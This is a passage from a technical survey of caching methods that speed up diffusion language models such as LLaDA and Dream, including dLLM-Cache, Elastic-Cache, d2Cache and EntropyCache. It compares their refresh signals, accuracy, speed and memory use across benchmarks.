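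Oved and Wolf's results with DualCache are also mixed. With the threshold rule, LLaDA scored 79.38% on GSM8K with the cache and 78.17% without it. On MBPP, it solved 18 fewer of the 500 problems with the cache, scoring 26.6% instead of 30.2%. Their cached runs used a separate implementation, so the cache may not explain all of the difference. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) concludes that caching lowers accuracy in most cases, but only slightly when refreshes are frequent.

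Block size determines how much text can change between refreshes. Wu and colleagues tried sizes from 4 to 256 on GSM8K. Small blocks gave the best accuracy but needed many full passes, while large blocks lowered accuracy, so they chose 32 as a compromise.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of cache age separately from that of block size on LLaDA-V, a version of LLaDA that also takes images. LLaDA-V did badly with small blocks even without a cache, so they kept a single block of 96 positions and refreshed the cache at fixed intervals. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, accuracy was 59.2% with a refresh every two or four steps, 58.2% with one every eight, 57.1% every 16 and 56.6% every 32. The decline suggests that older states do more harm, although the total loss is 2.6 points.

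### What the 27.6 times combines

The headline speedup was measured with LLaDA on GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt and 1,024 masks for the answer. The table shows how accuracy and speed changed with answer length when the prompt stayed the same. Both cached versions also use the threshold rule.

| Answer length | Plain | Threshold only | Threshold and prefix cache | Threshold and DualCache |
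|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 77.6 | 77.9 (3.3×) | 77.3 (10.0×) | 76.9 (9.4×) |
| 512 | 78.9 | 78.9 (6.1×) | 74.8 (13.9×) | 75.4 (15.8×) |
| 1,024 | 77.3 | 78.0 (13.3×) | 75.7 (18.6×) | 76.0 (27.6×) |

At 1,024 tokens, the threshold rule alone made generation 13.3 times faster by reducing the number of steps from 1,024 to about 100. DualCache made it another 2.1 times faster. It shortened the average step from 0.26 to 0.09 seconds, but the number of steps rose to about 140. Perhaps stale states make the network less confident, so fewer predictions reach the threshold. Oved and Wolf found a smaller rise on GSM8K, from 78.5 to 85.6 steps, but a slight fall on MBPP.

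The long answer also inflates the gain from the threshold rule. Plain LLaDA took 266 seconds per answer at 0.7 tokens per second, counting only tokens before the end-of-text marker. The average answer therefore had fewer than 200 such tokens, and padding filled about four-fifths of the 1,024 positions. Plain sampling spends a full step on each padding token, while the threshold rule can fill many at once. This would explain why 1,024 positions took only about 20 more steps than the 256 positions in Oved and Wolf's test. Time per answer fell from 266 to 12 seconds, a combined speedup of about 22 times.

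The same table gives the most direct test of freezing the suffix, since the prefix cache recomputes suffix positions and DualCache does not. Their scores differ by at most 0.6 points, or about eight problems out of 1,319, and DualCache scored higher at two of the three lengths. The larger losses come from adding the prefix cache, which lowered the score by 4.1 points at 512 tokens. This suggests that stale states in the prompt and finished blocks do more harm than those in the suffix, which fits the finding that masked positions receive little attention. The size of the loss is uncertain, because adding the prefix cache at 512 tokens lowered the score by only 0.4 points when the prompt had five examples instead of eight.

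The Greedy variant of dKV-Cache also kept old keys and values for masked positions, and it lost about four points on GSM8K. It recomputed only a small window of neighbours, so stale positions could be close to the token being decoded. DualCache recomputes the whole current block, so a token being decoded has stale masked positions close to it only if it is near the block's right edge.

DualCache saves the most time when the suffix is long. It was 1.5 times as fast as the prefix cache at 1,024 tokens but slightly slower at 256. All these speeds are for one text at a time. When Wu and colleagues processed 32 texts together with 16-token answers, the prefix cache still made LLaDA nearly five times faster, at 211 tokens per second instead of 43. But at large batch sizes, LLaDA with the prefix cache fell behind the autoregressive model LLaMA, which gains much more from processing many texts at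 once.

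## How does dLLM-Cache reuse attention and feed-forward outputs?

Liu and colleagues compared a diffusion model's activations at consecutive denoising steps and found that the prompt's activations barely changed. Most positions in the answer also changed little, but a small share changed a lot. Their method, dLLM-Cache, therefore rarely recomputes the prompt, but recomputes the most changed part of the answer at every step. Like dKV-Cache and Fast-dLLM, it is approximate and works on LLaDA and Dream without further training. Unlike them, it is a feature cache, so it also stores the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers.

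### Storing sublayer outputs

With only keys and values in the cache, the network still has to run all its layers on a position to predict a token there. dLLM-Cache stores four vectors for each position in each layer: the key, the value, the attention output and the feed-forward output. Because both sublayers add their outputs to the residual stream, a reused position needs only two additions to pass through a layer:

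layer output = current layer input + stored attention output + stored feed-forward output

Reusing the stored attention and feed-forward outputs at a position skips most of the layer's computation there. But if the position still holds a mask and every layer reuses its stored outputs, the final sum is the same as before, and so is the prediction. In LLaDA, the sampler can therefore decode a token from a prediction that the network made several steps earlier, when fewer tokens had been decoded.

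### Two refresh intervals and an update ratio

The first step is a full pass that fills the cache. After that, three settings control what the network recomputes:

- The prompt refresh interval, Kₚ, is the number of steps between full updates of the prompt's features. Liu and colleagues used values from 5 to 100.
- The answer refresh interval, Kᵣ, does the same for the answer. They used values from 1 to 8.
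- The update ratio, ρ, is the share of answer positions that the network recomputes at steps with neither refresh. They set it at 0.25.

In such a partial update, each layer first computes a new value vector for every answer position and compares it with the stored one by cosine similarity:

sⱼ = (vⱼ · ṽⱼ) / (‖vⱼ‖ ‖ṽⱼ‖)

Here vⱼ is the new value at position j and ṽⱼ is the stored one. The program selects the quarter of positions with the lowest similarity. At these positions, the layer computes queries and keys, attends to the whole sequence and runs the feed-forward sublayer. It overwrites the stored values at every answer position, but it overwrites the other three features only at the selected positions. All prompt features come from the cache.

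When dLLM-Cache refreshes the answer, it uses the prompt's stored keys and values, and when it refreshes the prompt, it can use stale ones from the answer. For the instruction-tuned LLaDA on GSM8K, it refreshes the prompt every 50 steps and the answer every 7, so the two refreshes never coincide after the first step of a 256-step run. No later pass recomputes everything from the text alone, whereas Fast-dLLM runs such a pass at the start of every block.

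### A partial update of eight tokens

Suppose the answer has eight positions. The network has just refreshed all of them, and the sampler has decoded position 4. At the next step, each layer updates two positions, a quarter of the eight.

The first layer's inputs are the vectors for the tokens themselves, so only the input at position 4 has changed. The new value there might have a similarity of 0.3 with the stored one, while the other seven positions have a similarity of 1. The program selects position 4 and then one of the seven tied positions, say position 5.

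| Feature | Positions 4 and 5 | Other six answer positions | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | new | new, but equal to the stored one | stored |
| Key | new | stored | stored |
| Attention output | new | stored | stored |
| Feed-forward output | new | stored | stored |

Position 5 attends to position 4 and so takes in the new token. Like Fast-dLLM, the method needs no one-step delay.

At the other six positions, the layer adds the same stored outputs to the same inputs. The second layer therefore receives new inputs only at positions 4 and 5, and its value test selects the same pair again. This repeats through the last layer. Among the masked positions, only position 5 gets a new prediction.

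### What the value test can detect

Liu and colleagues chose value vectors because changes in a token's value vector correlated strongly with changes in its attention and feed-forward outputs. They calculated this correlation for the quarter of answer tokens that had changed most between adjacent steps.

During partial updates, however, the test can identify newly decoded tokens but cannot rank the other positions by how outdated their stored outputs are. A position that keeps its token and its stored outputs receives the same input in every layer, so its value stays the same however much the surrounding text changes. In a 256-token answer with one new token per step, the new token takes one of the 64 places for recomputation, and rounding errors or the program's tie-breaking rule determine the other 63. Recomputing those 63 positions is still useful because it updates their outputs to reflect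 recently decoded tokens.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *SPA-Cache*, offer a theoretical argument for the value test. They start from a limit on how much the attention output oᵢ at position i can change between steps:

‖Δoᵢ‖ ≤ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ‖Δvⱼ‖ + Σⱼ |Δαᵢⱼ| ‖vⱼ‖

The first sum covers changes in the values that position i attends to, and the second covers changes in the attention weights. dLLM-Cache assumes that the second sum is small and that the first is at most a constant times ‖Δvᵢ‖, the change in the position's own value. A stable value then implies a nearly stable attention output. But the assumption about the first sum is close to the conclusion. It excludes the case where a position's own value stays the same while a token it attends to changes, which happens next to a newly decoded token.

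Their experiment on GSM8K only weakly supports preferring values to other vectors. LLaDA scored 78.62% without a cache and 78.59% when the test used values. It scored 77.29% with attention inputs, 77.21% with queries and 76.83% with keys, and each score has an uncertainty of about 1.1 points. Only attention outputs did clearly worse, at 73.92%. Sun and colleagues explain that these vectors all point in similar directions, which hides the differences between them.

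Liu and colleagues also found that, on GSM8K, choosing tokens with a test based on values or keys gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random over a wide range of update ratios. The value test did best at a ratio of about 0.25. A layer that picks a quarter of the positions at random misses a newly decoded token three times out of four, which may explain much of the difference.

Accuracy also depended on how the program measures change. It was 78.54% with cosine similarity but 55.95% with L2 distance, the length of the difference between two vectors. Liu and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity captures changes in meaning better. But both measures should find no change at the same positions, so the gap may come partly from how the program fills the remaining places.

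### Accuracy, operations and speed

The table shows results for the instruction-tuned models on six of the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last two columns compare the cached model with plain sampling.

| Model and benchmark | Kₚ, Kᵣ | Plain (%) | Cached (%) | Reduction in operations | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 50, 7 | 77.48 | 78.54 | 5.81× | 4.28× |
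| LLaDA, GPQA | 50, 6 | 29.01 | 29.01 | 8.08× | 5.26× |
| LLaDA, MATH | 50, 1 | 22.32 | 22.52 | 1.30× | 1.31× |
| LLaDA, MMLU-Pro | 51, 3 | 36.41 | 36.08 | 3.23× | 2.83× |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 100, 5 | 39.20 | 39.60 | 5.55× | 4.20× |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 25, 5 | 38.71 | 39.02 | 5.41× | 4.24× |
| Dream, GSM8K | 25, 2 | 77.55 | 76.80 | 4.62× | 3.84× |
| Dream, GPQA | 10, 8 | 34.38 | 33.93 | 4.83× | 3.97× |
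| Dream, MATH | 50, 1 | 38.28 | 37.62 | 3.03× | 2.66× |
| Dream, MMLU-Pro | 5, 1 | 43.79 | 43.96 | 1.67× | 1.56× |
| Dream, MBPP | 10, 8 | 57.00 | 56.80 | 4.40× | 3.52× |
| Dream, HumanEval | 50, 1 | 57.92 | 56.09 | 1.74× | 1.57× |

Most of the score changes are too small to interpret. Liu and colleagues report the same GSM8K setting for LLaDA twice, at 78.54% and 79.83%, so a difference of about a point means little. With caching, Dream solves three fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems. That test and the three others with Kᵣ = 1 recomputed the whole answer at every step, so they test only the reuse of prompt features.

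dLLM-Cache increased speed by less than it reduced operations. On GPQA, LLaDA needed 8.08 times fewer operations but ran only 5.26 times faster, partly because any partial update has a fixed overhead from starting GPU routines and moving data, however few tokens it recomputes. Liu and colleagues found a clear drop in speed even at very small update ratios.

The value test adds some computation. In LLaDA, computing a value takes about 17 million multiplications per position and layer, out of 218 million for all the layer's matrices. A partial update therefore does about 31% of the usual matrix work for the answer, with 25% for the selected positions and 6% for testing the rest. Sun and colleagues reduced the test's work by replacing the 4,096 numbers of each value with a 128-number summary, which raised speed modestly, from 165 to 179 tokens per second.

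Prompt positions need almost no computation between refreshes, so long prompts benefit most. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about long documents, dLLM-Cache reduced the number of operations for the base version of LLaDA by a factor of 9.1. This is the method's headline figure, and it measures operations, not time. The model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 34.56 to 36.10.

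The refresh intervals in the table vary by model and benchmark. Liu and colleagues say that the intervals balance precision and efficiency, and that the speedups do not depend on tuning them. The choice of intervals can still affect accuracy. On GSM8K, the base version of LLaDA scored 69.06% without a cache, 70.66% with intervals of 25 and 5, and 67.32% with intervals of 100 and 6. Jiang and colleagues list the need for complicated tuning as one of the method's weaknesses.

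### How refreshing affects accuracy

To test the prompt interval alone, Liu and colleagues recomputed LLaDA's whole answer at every step and refreshed the prompt's cache less and less often. Accuracy on GSM8K did not fall. When they instead refreshed the prompt at every step and lengthened the answer interval, with no partial updates in between, accuracy dropped sharply. With partial updates of a quarter of the answer, accuracy stayed close to the original even when the prompt was refreshed only every 50 steps.

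The sharp drop occurs because, without partial updates, LLaDA reuses every stored output in the answer, so its predictions for the masked positions don't change until the next refresh. With an interval of eight, the sampler decodes eight tokens from one set of predictions, much as plain sampling does with an eighth of the steps. The test therefore mainly measures the harm from choosing several tokens independently.

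Partial updates do not always help. Dream scored the same on GPQA with an update ratio of 0% as with 25%, though its scores were not far above guessing. On GSM8K, however, Sun and colleagues found that with their 128-number summary, reducing the ratio from 25% to 16% in every layer lowered LLaDA's score from 78.23% to 75.65%.

Liu and colleagues also argue mathematically that errors stay bounded. If δₖ is the error at step k, counting down towards the end of the run, then

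‖δₖ₋₁‖ ≤ Cₖ ‖δₖ‖, with Cₖ > 1

Errors can grow at every step, though partial updates slow their growth between refreshes of the answer. A refresh doesn't fully return the errors to about zero, as the argument assumes it does, because it still uses stale keys and values from the prompt and cannot undo a token that the sampler chose because of an earlier error.

### Memory

For T tokens, L layers and vectors of d numbers, the cache holds 4 × T × d × L numbers, twice as many as a cache of keys and values alone. At two bytes per number, this is about one megabyte per token for LLaDA. On GSM8K, the cache raised the base LLaDA model's peak memory use from 16.94 to 17.93 gigabytes, while LLaMA3 8B with its exact cache used 16.06 gigabytes.

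The difference in memory use between dLLM-Cache and other caches is larger on Dream. With 1,024-token answers, Jiang and colleagues measured average memory use of 19.15 gigabytes without a cache, 19.26 with Fast-dLLM and 20.05 with dLLM-Cache. Dream shares keys and values among attention heads, as Qwen2.5 does, so they take up little space. The sublayer outputs are full-width vectors and make up most of what dLLM-Cache stores. Liu and colleagues name memory use on long texts as a limitation of their method.

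### Comparisons with dKV-Cache and Fast-dLLM

Liu and colleagues, who developed dLLM-Cache, compared it with dKV-Cache and Fast-dLLM. Two other groups, Jiang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, also compared dLLM-Cache with Fast-dLLM. Both groups were promoting their own caches, but they had less reason to favour either method over the other.

Jiang and colleagues used the refresh intervals published by Liu and colleagues. The table gives their average scores over six benchmarks, with speed relative to plain sampling in brackets. The threshold rule is Fast-dLLM's rule for decoding several tokens per step.

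| Model and decoding | No cache | dLLM-Cache | Fast-dLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, one token per step | 43.6 (1.0×) | 43.8 (2.3×) | 43.4 (2.7×) |
| Dream, one token per step | 51.4 (1.0×) | 50.9 (2.1×) | 51.7 (2.6×) |
| LLaDA, threshold rule | 43.8 (5.5×) | 44.1 (10.1×) | 43.3 (8.5×) |
| Dream, threshold rule | 50.2 (11.5×) | 50.8 (19.0×) | 51.5 (15.3×) |

The two caches differ by less than a point in average accuracy. Fast-dLLM was faster with one token per step, but dLLM-Cache was faster with the threshold rule, probably because it refreshes after a set number of steps. It therefore needs fewer refreshes when the answer takes fewer steps, while Fast-dLLM still needs one full pass per block.

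Sun and colleagues tested the two models on seven benchmarks without the threshold rule, and dLLM-Cache was slower than Fast-dLLM in 13 of the 14 cases. On GSM8K, dLLM-Cache made LLaDA 2.3 times faster, compared with 3.0 times in the tests by Jiang and colleagues and 4.28 times in the original tests. The three groups used different graphics cards, which may explain part of the difference. LLaDA's accuracy on this benchmark fell to 78.24% with dLLM-Cache and to 76.80% with Fast-dLLM.

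The results for Dream on HumanEval are harder to reconcile. Sun and colleagues report that dLLM-Cache lowered the score from 58.54% to 45.12% and slowed generation to 0.8 times the original speed. Jiang and colleagues found almost no loss, from 56.7% to 56.5%, and a speed of 1.2 times the original. With the published setting for this test, dLLM-Cache recomputes the whole answer at every step, so a loss of 13 points is surprising. Sun and colleagues may have used different refresh intervals.

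## How do later methods decide that a cached state is too old?

dKV-Cache, Fast-dLLM and dLLM-Cache refresh on fixed schedules, which take no account of how much the activations have changed. A fixed schedule can spend a full pass on a cache that has hardly drifted, or leave a badly outdated one in place. The direct test would be to recompute the cache and compare, but that costs as much as the refresh itself. Later methods therefore look for a cheaper signal.

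Elastic-Cache compares attention weights between steps. d2Cache selects the positions the sampler will probably decode soon and those that receive the most attention. EntropyCache uses the network's uncertainty about the tokens the sampler has just decoded. All three produce approximate caches and need no further training.

### Drift by token and by layer

Cheong and colleagues measured how much LLaDA's value vectors change from one step to the next after the sampler decodes a token, averaging over 64 problems per benchmark. The table gives cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity).

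| Steps since decoding | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.644 | 0.659 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 40 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

dKV-Cache's one-step delay avoids storing the vector from before the large first change. The later changes are much smaller, but at five steps they are still about three to four times as large as at 40. A vector stored after one step therefore misses several more steps of settling.

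Nguyen-Tri and colleagues compared LLaDA's layers and found that drift also grows with depth. They offer a proof that deep layers drift more, but it assumes that changes die out in the shallow layers and persist in the deep ones. That assumption is nearly the conclusion, so the measurements are better evidence.

### Elastic-Cache: watching the most-attended token

Elastic-Cache, the method of Nguyen-Tri and colleagues, decodes within a sliding window of the leftmost masked positions, usually 16 or 32 of them. At each layer, the program finds the prompt or decoded token that receives the most attention from the window:

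m = argmaxⱼ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

Here i runs over the masked positions in the window and j over the prompt and decoded tokens. At the next step, the network processes the window, any token just decoded and these most-attended tokens. It reads everything else from the cache.

At each layer, the program compares the attention weights that the tracked tokens assign with those they assigned at the previous step. If the cosine similarity falls below a threshold γ, usually 0.9, the network recomputes all positions in every later layer. For example, if this first happens at layer 20 of LLaDA's 32, the network recomputes the whole sequence in layers 21 to 32 and keeps the cached keys and values in the first 20.

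To start recomputing at layer 21, halfway up, the network needs that layer's input at every position, so Elastic-Cache stores the vectors that enter each layer. These vectors can also be stale. In the published algorithm, the test can trigger recomputation only from the second layer upwards. After the initial pass, no step is guaranteed to rebuild the whole cache from the text alone, and new deep-layer states can be computed from old shallow-layer ones.

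Nguyen-Tri and colleagues chose the most-attended token because they expected it to drift least, so if it has changed, the others have presumably changed more. Their measurements only slightly support this expectation. On GSM8K, the average similarity between consecutive steps was 0.974 for the most-attended tokens and 0.973 for all cached tokens. The largest gap was on HumanEval, where the averages were 0.985 and 0.980.

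The test could still work if the tracked tokens' attention changes at the same steps as the other tokens' keys and values do. Nguyen-Tri and colleagues plotted both kinds of change by layer and step and found similar patterns, but did not report a correlation.

By their count, finding the most-attended tokens takes about 67 million multiplications for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or 0.5% of the work of attention. But when Cheong and colleagues timed their own implementation on one GSM8K problem, the decision logic took 14.5% of the running time. Operation counts leave out the time spent moving data, which may explain much of the gap.

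Varying the threshold shows how fewer refreshes affect accuracy. The table shows results on GSM8K with 512-token answers for LLaDA-1.5, a further-trained version of LLaDA. The update rate is the average share of layers that the network refreshes per step.

| γ | Update rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 76.0 | 142.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.81 | 77.6 | 138.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.17 | 79.5 | 131.2 |
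| 0.9 | 10.23 | 81.4 | 117.2 |
| 0.95 | 20.02 | 83.0 | 98.4 |

Accuracy rises with each row of the table, by seven points in total. Plain sampling scored 81.35%, so refreshing a tenth of the layers was enough to match it. Raising the update rate from the lowest setting to the highest reduced speed by less than a third.

Elastic-Cache's update rate also rose from 5.6% to 17.2% as the sampler decoded more tokens at once, without any change of settings. At four tokens per step, it scored 69.9%, compared with 64.7% for Fast-dLLM and 67.5% with no cache.

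Caching the masked positions beyond the window did no visible harm to accuracy. With a window of 16, it raised speed from 82.7 to 119.8 tokens per second, and accuracy was 81.4% with caching and 80.6% without. This agrees with the small difference between Fast-dLLM's two caches. But on HumanEval with 256-token answers, LLaDA-1.5's score fell from 43.29% with plain sampling to 36.59% with Elastic-Cache, a loss of 11 problems out of 164, compared with 14 for Fast-dLLM.

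### d2Cache: choosing positions by certainty and attention

d2Cache has no test for when to refresh. At every step, it selects some positions to recompute and leaves the others in the cache. Jiang and colleagues use one rule for masked positions and another for prompt and decoded tokens.

For masked positions, the rule follows from their finding that keys change quickly only in the last steps before decoding. The program therefore has to guess which positions are about to be decoded. It multiplies the network's confidence at position i by a measure of how much known text lies nearby:

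D(i) = Σⱼ exp(−|i − j|² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over all prompt and decoded tokens j, and σ is 10 by default. A known token next to i adds almost 1 to the sum, a token at a distance of 10 adds 0.61, and a token at a distance of 30 adds 0.01. For the first mask after a long stretch of text, D is about 12. For a mask 20 positions later, it is about 0.5, so even complete confidence at that mask gives a lower score than 5% confidence at the first mask. The network recomputes the 32 masked positions with the highest scores.

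To choose among prompt and decoded tokens, the program estimates how much each one influences the whole sequence. It averages the attention weights over heads, adds the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, and rescales each row to sum to one. Multiplying the resulting matrices across layers gives a single table of influences, a technique called attention rollout:

C⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾ C⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, with C⁽⁰⁾ = I

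The influence of token j is the sum of column j after the last layer. The network recomputes the smallest set of tokens that together account for more than a tenth of the total influence.

Attention rollout measures how important a token is, not how stale its cached state is. The direct error from a stale value is its drift multiplied by the attention weight it receives. Elastic-Cache tries to detect when the drift has grown, while d2Cache refreshes tokens that receive large weights. Jiang and colleagues report no correlation between influence and drift, and if Nguyen-Tri and colleagues are right, the most-attended tokens change slightly less than average. Refreshing influential tokens can still reduce the total error, because a small change in one of them may matter more than a large change in a token that receives almost no attention. Since d2Cache sets no maximum age, a prompt token with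 little influence can keep the same keys and values for a very long time.

Jiang and colleagues found that recomputing masked positions only during the phase of rapid change was faster than also recomputing them earlier, and scored about the same or better on Dream.

In Cheong and colleagues' timing test, d2Cache spent 9.2% of its running time on decisions, and most of that went to attention rollout. Jiang and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation because it uses only the first five of Dream's 28 layers. On GSM8K, it raised speed only from 12.25 to 12.61 tokens per second and lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 71.8%. The choice of tokens therefore matters a good deal for mathematics, though results on the two programming benchmarks hardly changed.

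In the main tests, the models decoded one token per step on a consumer graphics card, with answers of 256 or 512 tokens. The table gives the base models' average scores over six benchmarks, with speed relative to plain sampling in brackets.

| Model | No cache | dLLM-Cache | Fast-dLLM | d2Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 40.4 | 39.6 (2.5×) | 39.6 (2.8×) | 40.7 (3.4×) |
| Dream | 48.7 | 46.8 (2.2×) | 49.1 (2.5×) | 50.8 (3.3×) |

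Results were similar on the instruction-tuned models, where d2Cache averaged 44.4 on LLaDA and 53.4 on Dream at 3.5 times the speed of plain sampling. These averages don't show that LLaDA's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 37.5% to 33.1%.

Part of the higher accuracy comes from a different decoding order. By default, d2Cache also uses its score for masked positions to choose which token to decode, so the text grows roughly from left to right without blocks. On GSM8K, with no cache and no blocks, the instruction-tuned LLaDA scored 57.5% when it decoded by confidence and 79.0% when it decoded by how much known text was nearby. Adding d2Cache to the latter gave 79.2%. When Jiang and colleagues used ordinary blocks instead, LLaDA scored 76.9% with the cache and 77.6% without it. The cache itself therefore had little effect on accuracy in this test.

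### EntropyCache: refreshing after uncertain tokens

Cheong and colleagues wanted a signal whose cost does not grow with the length of the text or the number of layers. They use entropy, a measure of how widely the network spreads its probability over the vocabulary. After each step, the program calculates the entropy of the prediction behind every newly decoded token and takes the highest:

E = maxᵢ (−Σᵥ pᵢᵥ log pᵢᵥ)

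Here i runs over the newly decoded positions and v over the vocabulary. If E exceeds a threshold τ = 1.5, the next step is a full pass over the sequence. Otherwise the network processes only the current masked positions and up to 64 of the tokens most recently decoded since the last full pass. It recomputes these recent tokens because their states settle slowly after decoding.

The idea behind the signal is that when the network gives a token a probability close to 1, its states at other positions already reflect that token, so filling it in changes them little. If the probability was spread over several tokens, choosing one adds new information, and the states at other positions change in response.

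With natural logarithms, an even split between four tokens gives an entropy of 1.39 and one between five gives 1.61, so the threshold lies between the two. Fast-dLLM's rule for decoding several tokens at once usually accepts tokens that reach a confidence of 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 of the probability for the rest of the vocabulary. Even if that remainder were spread evenly over LLaDA's other 126,463 tokens, the entropy would be just under 1.5, so such a token can never trigger a refresh in LLaDA. When the two methods are combined, full passes therefore follow only those steps at which no prediction reached 0.9 and the sampler had to accept the most confident one.

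Cheong and colleagues tested the link with drift by recording the highest entropy at each step and the average change in LLaDA's value vectors at the next step. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together, was 0.62 on GSM8K, 0.61 on MBPP, 0.56 on Math500 and 0.38 on HumanEval. They left out steps that only fill the end of the answer with end-of-text tokens, because those tokens have almost no entropy but still cause noticeable drift. A refresh at those steps would be wasted, since the answer is already complete.

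These correlations are moderate, and the average covers every position, including the newly decoded ones that the network recomputes anyway. A correlation with drift at the cached positions alone would be a better test of the rule. Computing the signal took only 71 milliseconds, or 0.5% of the running time, on the problem that Cheong and colleagues timed.

They also removed each part of the method in turn. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Every run used the rule for decoding several tokens at once, and the averages cover GSM8K, Math500, MBPP and HumanEval.

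| | No cache | EntropyCache | No recent tokens recomputed | No entropy refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 78.5 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 74.1 |
| LLaDA, average | 52.9 | 52.3 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 74.9 | 74.3 | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| Dream, average | 55.1 | 56.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |

Without entropy refreshes, the prompt's keys and values never change after the first pass, and a decoded token's keys and values stay fixed once 64 newer tokens have been decoded. On GSM8K, this lowered LLaDA's accuracy by about four points, but the model still solved nearly three-quarters of the problems.

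EntropyCache's entropy test sets no maximum age for a stored state, so a run of confident predictions can postpone the next refresh indefinitely. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, most steps had low entropy, and EntropyCache made LLaDA 107 times faster than plain sampling. Accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 57.9% without a cache at the same confidence threshold. The entropy test may miss some harmful drift when predictions stay confident, although the other caches also lost accuracy on these tasks.

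### Why the reported speedups cannot be ranked

Nguyen-Tri and colleagues report a 45.1x speedup for Elastic-Cache, Cheong and colleagues report 26.4x for EntropyCache, and Jiang and colleagues report 3.5x for d2Cache. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the first two include the gain from decoding several tokens per step and the third does not. The next table separates this gain from the gain due to caching, using tests in which all three methods decoded several tokens at once.

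| Method and test | Total | Without a cache | Added by the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-Cache, LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | 45.1× | 6.6× | 6.8× |
| EntropyCache, LLaDA, four benchmarks | 15.2× | 4.2× | 3.6× |
| EntropyCache, Dream, four benchmarks | 26.4× | 7.8× | 3.4× |
| d2Cache, LLaDA, six benchmarks | 16.9× | 5.5× | 3.1× |
| d2Cache, Dream, six benchmarks | 23.6× | 11.5× | 2.0× |

Answer length also has a large effect on the speedup. Elastic-Cache was 45.1 times faster than plain sampling with 512 masks, but 8.7 times faster with 256 masks on the same model and benchmark. Doubling the length cut the speed of plain sampling from 6.7 to 2.6 tokens per second, while Elastic-Cache's rose from 58 to 117.

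Papers can also use the same name for different versions of a competing method. Jiang and colleagues describe Fast-dLLM as recomputing the current block and everything after it, which is the prefix-cache version. Cheong and colleagues tested the DualCache version, which is faster on long answers. Nguyen-Tri and colleagues used a data-centre graphics card, while the other two groups used a consumer one.

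A comparison is fairer when all the methods run in the same code on the same machine. Cheong and colleagues did this for four caches, with answers of up to 512 tokens on the same four benchmarks as before. Every row except the first uses the rule for decoding several tokens at once.

| Method | LLaDA accuracy (%) | LLaDA tokens/s | Dream accuracy (%) | Dream tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 52.2 | 3.0 | 55.6 | 3.1 |
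| No cache | 52.9 | 12.5 | 55.1 | 24.1 |
| Fast-dLLM (DualCache) | 50.4 | 37.2 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Elastic-Cache | 52.0 | 27.0 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| d2Cache | 51.0 | 39.1 | 54.5 | 74.0 |
| EntropyCache | 52.3 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 81.9 |

Cheong and colleagues found Elastic-Cache slower than Fast-dLLM on both models, but Nguyen-Tri and colleagues found it faster. On GSM8K with 256-token answers, Cheong and colleagues measured 23.5 tokens per second for Elastic-Cache and 32.5 for Fast-dLLM, while Nguyen-Tri and colleagues measured 58.0 and 53.7. Nguyen-Tri and colleagues also found that Elastic-Cache used less memory than plain sampling or Fast-dLLM. Cheong and colleagues found that it used about a gigabyte more than d2Cache or EntropyCache because it stores extra vectors.

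Cheong and colleagues were testing their own method, EntropyCache, against rivals, so this comparison is not independent, and they may have implemented the other caches less efficiently than their inventors did. However, EntropyCache scored lowest of the four caches on four benchmarks with longer reasoning, averaging 48.6% compared with 51.2% for LLaDA without a cache. The other three also lowered LLaDA's average by between two and three points.

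The same group varied each method's settings on GSM8K, so we can compare the signals at settings where the network recomputes about the same share of keys and values.

| Method | LLaDA share recomputed | LLaDA accuracy (%) | Dream share recomputed | Dream accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntropyCache | 11.4% | 78.8 | 12.3% | 74.3 |
| d2Cache | 12.0% | 77.4 | 11.8% | 74.6 |
| Elastic-Cache | 11.3% | 78.1 | 11.0% | 69.4 |

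On LLaDA, three very different signals work about equally well, with differences about as large as chance would produce. Only Elastic-Cache on Dream does clearly worse. EntropyCache is faster mainly because its decisions take less computation.

Comparing an adaptive method with a fixed schedule that does the same amount of recomputation would show whether the signals trigger updates at the right times. Nguyen-Tri and colleagues came closest to this test by adapting DeepCache, an image-model method that updates at fixed intervals. On GSM8K with 512-token answers, DeepCache scored 83.1% when updating every ten steps and 81.4% when updating every 20. The adaptive method, Elastic-Cache, scored 83.7% and was more than twice as fast, but it apparently tracked 15 tokens per layer instead of one for this comparison. Adaptive timing seems to have improved speed much more than accuracy.

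The available comparisons for outputs of 1,024 tokens come from the papers that introduced d2Cache and Elastic-Cache. Jiang and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Dream on four benchmarks, decoding one token per step. d2Cache was 5.0 times faster than plain sampling, Fast-dLLM 2.2 times and dLLM-Cache 1.7 times. The long suffix in this test particularly disadvantages Fast-dLLM's prefix cache. Compared with no caching, d2Cache raised average accuracy from 55.4% to 57.0% but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 68.5% to 66.3%. Nguyen-Tri and colleagues ran LLaDA on GSM8K with five examples in the prompt. Elastic-Cache generated 169.8 tokens per second with 75.2% accuracy, and Fast-dLLM generated 25.0 with 76.0% accuracy.

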